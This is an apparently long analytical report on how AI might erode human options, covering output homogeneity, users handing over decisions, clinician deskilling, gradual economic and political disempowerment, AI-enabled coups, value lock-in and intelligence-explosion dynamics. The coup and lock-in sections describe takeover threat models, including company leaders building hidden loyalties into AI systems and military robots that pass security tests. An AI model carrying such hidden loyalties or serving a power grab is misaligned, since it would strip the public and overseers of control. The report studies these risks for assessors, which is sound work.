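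Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format, so they will look alike next to answers to unrelated requests, a comparison that Jiang and colleagues describe as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original research exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

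Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 80.5 percent of 750 descriptions of time they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of the original answers, which they reanalysed. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team knows how often people today would do so. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Without a human baseline, nobody can say whether these models narrow human expression or copy it faithfully.

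The sameness also depends partly on how people ask. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The strongest wording reduced the most common idea from 48 percent of classifiable answers to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. So users who think to ask for less predictable suggestions can get them, but it isn't clear that they get a wider range of ideas. A developer could build such an instruction into the product for everyone.

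A shared stock of ideas does little harm to someone naming a shop. It matters more to someone who asks three AI systems whether to leave a job and mistakes their agreement for three independent opinions. Both papers measured what models produce. To find out whether AI narrows what people choose, an assessor has to count what people choose after asking an AI and compare it with the choices of similar people who didn't ask one.

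### How often people hand over decisions

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of this in ordinary use. The researchers had Claude models screen 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and rate them for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. The researchers did not read the conversations themselves. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's beliefs, which the models found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

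Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. In 0.018 percent of conversations, about 1 in 5,500, there were signs that a user had acted on the AI's words against their own values. One typical regret was "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret sending a message don't necessarily go back and tell the chatbot.

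These are estimates for one product, made by its developer's own models. More than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Among conversations that users rated, the share that were worrying rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the AI changed, the users became more open about their troubles, or different people started leaving ratings.

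The figures also don't measure lost options. A user who has Claude write a break-up message could usually still write one. *Who's in Charge?* says that even losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as when people who have satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. The conversations closest to a real loss are those in which users depended on the AI for everyday functioning, for instance asking whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user had no other support left, because friends, family or therapists were absent, estranged or rejected. Dependence on AI may have caused some of that isolation, but isolated people may also be more likely to turn to an AI.

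Sturgeon and colleagues approached the question from the AI's side. They tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, with 500 made-up user messages for each. OpenAI's model o3 marked the answers:

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid value manipulation | Going along with an unusual value the user states, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
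| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who asks the AI to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helping a student towards an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

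The differences between developers are more informative than the averages. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent and xAI's 17.8 percent. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on value manipulation, at 25.1 percent. Its Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored only 12 to 24 percent. Several of the newest models in the test asked far more clarifying questions than older ones, though. All of these models are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current products, but they do show that developers can produce such behaviour and then lose it.

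Some of these tests bear directly on the claim about intent alignment. In the learning tests, the student asks for help without the answer, so an assistant that gives the answer has failed to do what the user wanted. But in the tests about decisions and relationships, the assistant scores well by resisting the user. Grok, from xAI, did well on the behaviours that mostly fit with following instructions and worst on the two that most require pushing back. Doing what people ask can therefore conflict with protecting their judgement, as Mitelut and colleagues say, though here the conflict appears in single answers rather than in a slow change of values.

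Whether resistance protects people's options is debatable. A lonely person who wants an AI companion, or an exhausted one who only wants a recommendation, loses something when the assistant refuses. When 468 people rated a sample of the answers, they agreed with one another only weakly (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge agreed better with their average rating (0.58). Sturgeon and colleagues advise against trying to maximise the scores. An assessor can still use the tests one behaviour at a time, after deciding which behaviours matter for the product.

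### Whether skills fade when AI does the work

People who habitually ask AI lose an option once they can no longer manage without it. Krook expects people to lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and even care for others as they outsource more of each. The best measurements of such a loss are for a much narrower skill, finding growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. Doctors look for these with a camera during a colonoscopy, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

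Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the software caused the drop, a few months of using it made experienced doctors noticeably worse at working without it. But the study did not assign examinations at random, and the review notes that the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain the difference.

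Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their comparison in advance. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The table gives the share in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

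| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while it was running. Their rate after its removal looks like a lasting gain, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, and the gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors. Using the software neither improved nor reduced their own skill. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7 percent lower after the software than before it, with a plausible range from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher, compared with a 31 percent fall in Poland. A modest loss of skill is still possible, because the two teams counted different kinds of growth and six doctors is a small sample, but the Norwegian result makes a loss as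 large as the Polish estimate less likely. An editorial on other research, by Okumura and colleagues, is more hopeful still, and its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, summarizes its view of the results.

AI therefore let the inexperienced doctors do more for patients, but only while they had it. A hospital can find out how much its doctors depend on the tool only by having them work without it from time to time.

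Colonoscopy also makes it easier to keep the skill, because doctors still practise steering the camera and studying the screen while the software is on. Someone who lets an AI write every difficult letter or make every hard choice gets no practice. The colonoscopy results are therefore weak evidence about skills that people stop using altogether, which are the ones Krook worries about.

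## Checking whether the economy and the state still need people

The Polish and Norwegian hospitals still needed their doctors, whatever the software did to their skills. Doctors would lose more than a skill if hospitals could manage without them, because much of people's influence over employers and governments comes from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take this influence away from nearly everyone, even if no AI system seized power or disobeyed people.

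Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems can't run without people. A government that ruins its farmers and clerks soon runs short of food and taxes, whether or not it holds elections. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states serving people, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did the work instead, the dependence would end. Deliberate pressure would weaken too, because a strike wouldn't hurt an employer who didn't need the strikers.

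### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, so what people want determines most of what the economy produces. The money they spend comes mainly from wages. If AI replaces their labour and nothing else changes, that money goes to whoever owns the AI, and the economy shifts towards producing what those owners want.

Bargaining is probably the first option people would lose. Suppose a port loses $1 million a day when its dockers strike. If machines can keep nine tenths of the cargo moving, the same strike costs the port $100,000 a day, so the port can wait ten times as long before giving in. The dockers still have the legal right to strike, and may strike as often as before, but they no longer have a real chance of winning.

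Workers could leave for another employer, but only while other employers want people. They could also start a business. AI makes that cheaper, so this option may improve for years. It gets worse later if customers have less to spend and a rival with more computing power can copy any good idea within days.

Firms have strong reasons to replace people with AI. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Training a skilled worker takes years, while copying an AI takes very little time. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Kulveit and colleagues describe another pressure, which can start before AI can do a job. If firms and students expect the job to disappear, they stop investing in training for it, which leaves fewer good human candidates and makes the switch to AI more attractive.

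*Who's in Charge?* expects people to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, not necessarily with AI on its own. If the people on those teams mostly defer to the AI, and the teams still outperform everyone else, the work could drift away from human values. Employment figures wouldn't show this, because people would still hold all the jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people live well on shares or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Entertainment might be nearly free while housing is unaffordable. Rosa also lost her electricity to a data centre, but in this case the data centre would get it by paying more.

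AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, in addition to other risks. This is one person's judgement, and most of the steps behind it can't be checked against historical precedent.

### The state

States have needed people to pay taxes, run the administration and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive institutions. Rulers have to educate people to get skilled workers, and they have to offer soldiers something to motivate them. Kulveit and colleagues believe such investments helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations.

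Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a state needs its people less. A government funded by oil doesn't have to tax its citizens, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), predicts that a state funded by AI taxes would also lose its incentive to look after people.

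Norway is an exception to the comparison. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a windfall. But the example is only limited reassurance, because Norway still needs its teachers, police officers and taxpayers, and a state run by AI might need none of them.

Different options disappear as AI takes over different functions of the state:

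- When AI profits replace income tax, people can no longer put pressure on a government by withholding work or money. Emigrating loses its force as well. The country they leave hardly misses them, and other countries have less reason to let them in.
- When machines replace police and soldiers, nobody is left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it starts. Protest and revolt, the last resort of people without a vote, would then have little chance of success.
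- When AI drafts and interprets the law, people may be unable to understand a rule or contest a decision without help from another AI.

People could keep the right to vote but lose their influence over government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which elections still take place and representatives still vote, but the representatives only ratify what AI systems recommend. The AI systems hold the real power, and citizens can no longer change anything by voting. The scenario is not an evidence-based forecast, but the loss it describes would be easy to overlook because elections would continue.

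### Culture

In a less familiar argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and art as things that spread from person to person and compete with one another. Some spread because they help people, like recipes or ways of settling disputes, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. All of them have needed living people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it tended to disappear too. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become.

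AI can now write, recommend and consume cultural works, so an idea could thrive because machines pass it on easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the persona entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar persona in models from other companies.

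Sydney did little damage, and the limit that AI might remove was never strict, since slavery and foot-binding lasted for centuries. The more practical worry is that people may struggle to be heard. Anyone founding a newspaper, a religion or a political movement needs other people's attention, and AI could compete for it around the clock with material made for each reader. Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely result to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but little influence over the states they live in.

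Avoiding AI also gets harder as more people use it. If most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, a person who avoids it gives up much of their social life. Kulveit and colleagues mention lawyers as an existing example, because most people can't deal with a court without one.

### How one loss leads to another

These systems ordinarily restrain one another. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. But they can also influence one another in ways that work against people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers would have the same motive to lobby against limits on replacing them, and more money to do so each year.

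Attempts to repair one system can also put too much strain on another. Suppose automation destroys most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI. This would solve poverty, but citizens would lose the leverage they had when the government depended on their work, and the government could threaten to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. It could also happen if people asked the state to protect them from harmful AI content, because that would give the state more control over what they read.

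*Policy myopia* suggests another reason why nobody might step in. Governments use up their attention and money responding to visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry. A slow decline in people's economic role never becomes an emergency, so it continues without a response.

Writers disagree about where the trouble would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, because culture gives people the values by which they govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms, which it says radicalised politics and changed elections. Researchers still dispute how large those effects were, so the example is weak evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) starts from the economy, where people who lose earning power lose political influence as a result. An assessor doesn't have to choose between these accounts, but should be wary of a plan that protects one system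 by relying on another under the same pressure.

### When a small group needs nobody else

The scenarios so far could happen without anyone wanting the outcome. But a few people might want it, and AI could make it much easier for them to take power.

Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament, but the elite unit they were counting on refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, even in established democracies. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people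 buy, including military robots that pass every security test. Or a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use its skill in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to get so far ahead that nobody could stop them.

Progress in intent alignment, which means making AI do what its user wants, would help a coup leader unless it also made AI refuse orders to carry out a coup. If obedient AI replaced soldiers and civil servants, their option of refusing would disappear, and although only some of them ever use it, it protects everyone else.

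The rulers would have more options than anyone in history, but the loss of options would still count as broad unless they used theirs to help everyone else.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. They want data centres and the chip supply spread across several democratic countries, and they want many parties to have access to the best AI.

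How near the danger is depends on how many people a coup would still need. Even if machines did the office work, a coup would need guards for buildings, mechanics for vehicles and workers to keep the power on, and as long as people do those jobs, they can refuse. Self-improving AI matters more in a coup than in the gradual scenarios, because it could turn a short lead over rivals into a very large one before they caught up.

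### Lock-in

Tyrannies have so far ended. Rulers die, and their successors want something different. Officials defect, subjects rebel, foreign armies invade, and over a few generations even loyal believers change their minds. Lock-in happens when none of this works any more and a regime or a set of values becomes very hard to change.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could deal with nearly all of these causes of change. An AI that doesn't age could preserve a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. To keep a founder's intentions from being misremembered, a computer could store many copies of the same AI, compare them, and repair any that had drifted. AI officials built to share the regime's goals would not defect. A regime that already dominated the world would have no foreign rivals. They concluded that AI would make it technically possible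 to preserve a set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

This is a claim about what is possible, and it has demanding conditions. Someone would have to know how to build AI that reliably pursues the values it is given, and have enough power to stop everyone else from interfering. Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the idea in his writing about AI, had earlier called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The work by Finnveden and colleagues fills some of that gap, but it can't show that a real institution would stay stable for so long, since nobody has experience with such an institution.

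An assessor concerned with human options can set aside whether a regime could last trillions of years, because outlasting everyone alive when it began would require far less perfect copying and repair.

Values can also become fixed without a tyrant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* supposes that people had trained AI systems in the 1960s. The systems would have absorbed moral views that many people then accepted. If schools, courts and newspapers had come to rely on those systems, later generations would have found the views much harder to question. We have little reason to think today's values are the first without serious mistakes.

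A gradual loss of human influence could become permanent without anyone in charge, although definitions of lock-in often assume a single power. *what is lock in* compares several definitions, including one by Riedel in which an AI with unchanging values sits at the top of the world order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to preserve their citizens' influence, the strongest economies might be those where people had the least influence. Every country might then prefer to turn back if the others did too, but none would dare to go first. They would be stuck with a result that no one had chosen or had the power to undo.

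Either form would turn a broad and deep loss into a catastrophe by the test of breadth, depth and reversibility. The two forms need different remedies. Splitting power among many rivals makes it harder for one ruler to lock anything in but does nothing about a trap that consists of rivalry.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

**Ownership.** People could keep their income, and perhaps their influence, by owning shares in the companies that use AI. This looks like decent protection for their living standards but poor protection for their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example only partly applies, because the aristocrats' wealth was in land while the growth was in factories. Somebody who owned a small part of every company wouldn't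 fall behind in the same way. But most people own few shares or none, a small shareholder has almost no say in what a company does, and a share is worth something only as long as a court will enforce the owner's rights.

**Votes.** Retired people support the sceptic's case that votes can have force without labour behind them. They do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. But nobody has seen a country where all voters are in this position. Today's workers have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to retire one day, and police officers and soldiers have another because their own parents may be pensioners.

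Settling claims on AI wealth early, while governments still need people, would help. *Position* makes this case for its token tax. But a token tax alone would give the government the kind of income that makes oil states unresponsive to their citizens. Much would depend on whether the money reached people as a right that the government couldn't easily withdraw.

**Aligned AI.** AI systems that did what people wanted could warn them about these risks and speak up for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the pace of an automated economy. But most AI systems will work for a particular client, such as a company that wants a smaller wage bill. A delegate's bargaining power is also limited by its client's position, so even an excellent negotiator can't get much for dockers whom the port doesn't need.

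MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers could help with many problems, but think some of these problems will arrive before the advisers do. They also argue that an agreement to share power must be made before anyone knows who will hold it, which makes sense because whoever ends up with it would have little reason to sign afterwards.

**Competition among AIs.** Rival AI companies let customers switch providers, and rival powers make a coup or a worldwide lock-in harder. But competition between employers has helped workers because employers were competing to hire them. When employers compete on cost instead, and AI is cheaper, competition pushes people out of work.

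**Past automation.** Looms, tractors and computers destroyed jobs, but people ended up with more kinds of work to choose from than before. This is the objection with the most historical support. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI, unlike the loom, isn't confined to one task, and can increasingly decide which calculations are needed as well as do them.

In a simple model inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete. While many tasks still need people, better machines make those tasks more valuable. When only a few such tasks are left, too many people compete for them. If the model is right, rising wages are not evidence of safety, and the hopeful and gloomy views predict much the same thing for a long time. In a speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in July, its governor Michael Barr treated it as an open question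 whether AI will bring valuable skills to more people or strengthen those who already have an advantage.

**Continued progress.** *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including those of Krook and of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair description, because although the argument doesn't require sudden jumps, it does require AI to become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If progress stopped while AI still couldn't do a third of jobs, employers and states would still need a great many people, who could still strike. Anyone who expects such a plateau should give this route much less weight, though little in the past two years points to one.

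### What to track

Labour's share of income is the easiest indicator to find, and in the United States it is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau's index for the third quarter implies that it fell further, to about 52.4 percent, compared with about 53.3 percent a year earlier. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader Commerce Department measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. That share has dropped below half, while corporate profits have reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

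| US measure | Latest value | Earlier values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour share, business excluding farms | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 60–65% from the Second World War until 2001 |
| Employees' pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | At least half in every full year since 1929 |

AI can't have caused most of this decline, which began in 2001, as Barr noted in a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other things. Using a series that leaves out certain taxes, the data company Haver Analytics finds that labour's share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022. Haver concluded from data to early 2026 that the further fall many people expect AI to cause "hasn't happened yet". The bureau's figures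 have fallen since then, but two quarters are too few to tell whether AI is pushing the share down.

The same release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics contains a more reassuring number. Hours worked were 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier, while output was 2.5 percent higher. Employers were getting more out of people's work, but they were not yet doing without it. If hours started to fall year after year while output kept growing, that would be much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. (They write that labour's share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. They use a different dataset, but the bureau's series makes that stability look doubtful.)

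None of these figures measures bargaining power directly. An assessor could add how often strikes win their main demand and how many people who quit find a comparable job within a few months.

To check whether officials still make the state's decisions, auditors can compare how often officials overrule an AI with how often it is wrong. Suppose audits show that a benefits office's system makes mistakes in 5 percent of cases, and officials overrule it in 0.1 percent. Then at least 49 of every 50 mistakes get through, so the officials are not really deciding. This comparison is better than an official count of the decisions AI makes, which could mislead because a decision with a human signature may still be the AI's. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in courts, policy and security but give no current figures.

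Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how much companies' AI systems spend without supervision, what share of the most popular content is still made by people, and how complex laws have become. Legal complexity is a doubtful measure, since tax codes were hard to read long before AI. The risk of a coup can be judged by estimating how many people would have to cooperate before someone could use the army or the police against the public. That number should stay large, and a government that automates its security forces should be able to state it.

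The most useful indicator may be how much people and organisations would lose by opting out of AI, because it shows whether people could still reverse the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority to switch off an AI system, and physical access to it, but have no workable alternative. A company can choose to keep people in charge if doing so costs 2 percent of its revenue, but at 40 percent it would go out of business before the choice did any good. For an individual, the equivalent is the extra time and money it takes to find a job, see a doctor or file a tax return without AI.

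No one knows what level of any of these indicators is dangerous, and Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds among the open research questions. We can at least test directly how hard it is to opt out, with a test like the one for doctors who rely on their software. A whole hospital or tax office can run without its AI for a day and record what stops working and how long the queues get.

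## Estimating how long a loss could still be reversed

A hospital that can run for a day without its AI this year may be unable to next year. People can reverse a loss only while they have the means to, and doing so takes time. They have to notice the loss, enough of them have to agree on what to do, and then somebody has to do it. If this takes longer than the means last, a broad and deep loss turns from a setback into a catastrophe.

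Suppose the hospital can manage without its AI as long as half of its staff still know how, and that every year a fifth of those who know how retire or forget. It will drop below half just after the third year. If it takes 24 months to get from the first warning to a retrained staff, the warning has to come within about 13 months. At that point nearly four fifths of the staff can still do the work, and nothing looks wrong. The general rule is:

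latest safe start = time until the means are gone − time needed to respond

AI also keeps improving while people respond. A capability that doubles every year grows 4-fold in 24 months, while one that doubles every three months grows 256-fold. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 12-month response | Growth during a 24-month response |
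| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 7 months | 3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |

People could lose none of their options during a 64-fold rise in AI capability, or lose them all after the first doubling. But a remedy designed for the AI they first noticed will have to work on a very different one. A quicker response helps most when AI is improving fastest. Shortening the response time from 24 to 12 months halves the growth in the table's top row and cuts it to a sixteenth in the bottom row.

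### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a hundred years' worth of new technology in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's contribution is about as large as people's, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate.

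They illustrate the effect by replaying the years since 1925 at ten times the speed. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been given only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

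If technological change sped up tenfold, people would have less time to respond to each development, because they can't think, argue or learn ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

Research probably won't speed up by the same amount in every field. Mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation, while drug development has to wait for slow experiments. People would therefore probably have less time to protect options that depend on software than those that depend on medicines.

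### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

The table of doubling times assumes a steady pace. Self-improvement could make each doubling quicker than the last, or improvements could get so hard to find that progress slows. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) work out what determines which happens. They assume AI can already do every task in AI research and the number of computers stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software.

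In their simplest model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two AI researchers. They write twice as fast, but the easy ideas have gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down. If it needs only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up:

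| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, progress neither speeds up nor slows down, because the number of researchers also doubles. In the fast case, the doubling times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, that means infinite progress in eight months. Physical limits would slow progress at some point, but nobody knows how far off they are.

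Eth and Davidson express the condition with a number r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

- If r is above 1, progress speeds up.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace.
- If r is below 1, progress fades.

In the table, r is about 0.6 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast one.

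Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. The research group Epoch did this for image recognition and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. These figures come from years in which researchers also got more and better computers, so Eth and Davidson lower their own estimate for a fixed number of computers to between about 0.5 and 2. That range includes values above and below 1, so we can't use the model to predict whether software progress would speed up or slow down.

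Even if progress is slowing down, it could still be too fast for people to keep up with. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, and more than a hundredfold over the 24 months of the reaction-time example.

### The limits set by computers and experiments

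AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think, so adding many more researchers may not speed up research much if computing power stays fixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two necessary conditions for an explosion. One is that extra thinking must be a good enough substitute for extra computing power. The other concerns how quickly researchers use up the good ideas.

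*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes about two thirds of research output to computing power and one third to researchers. With a fixed number of computers, doubling the number of researchers would therefore increase research output by only 26 percent (2^(1/3) = 1.26). This cuts the effective value of r to a third, so Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition becomes about 0.5 and progress slows.

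Eth and Davidson reasonably reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a model that once needed a data centre can be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run that experiment. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if the discoveries that matter show up only in the largest models, small experiments won't help much. The dispute is therefore about how well results from small models carry over to large ones. Researchers could test that now, for instance by randomly assigning teams different amounts of computing power.

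Training the most powerful models can also take months in a large data centre, which would limit how quickly one generation could follow another. Developers could shorten training by using part of every gain in efficiency to finish sooner. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

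A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. This informed guess depends on the same uncertain value of r.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic's June article. With Claude writing most of the company's code, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

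Even a real gain of this size wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work eight times as fast, and people do the rest at the same speed as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 30, with 10 for the AI's share and 20 for the people's, so it goes 3.3 times as fast. Even if AI became infinitely fast, the project would still take 20 days. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, since people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

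The company's other tests suggest which parts of the work still need people. Claude is extremely good at reaching a target someone else has set. When told to speed up code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In the safety project where Claude agents designed their own experiments, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak and a strong result, using about $18,000 of computing. Two people had closed 23 percent in a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and difficulties like this would keep large experiments necessary.

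Claude's judgement about what to try next is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step and asked its models for a better one. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In a further 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

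In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the lab's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). He seems to have meant that AI helps to improve its successors, not that it builds them alone. Such help could keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, so the two statements can both be true. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. That control may matter more for people's ability to change course than AI's share of the coding.

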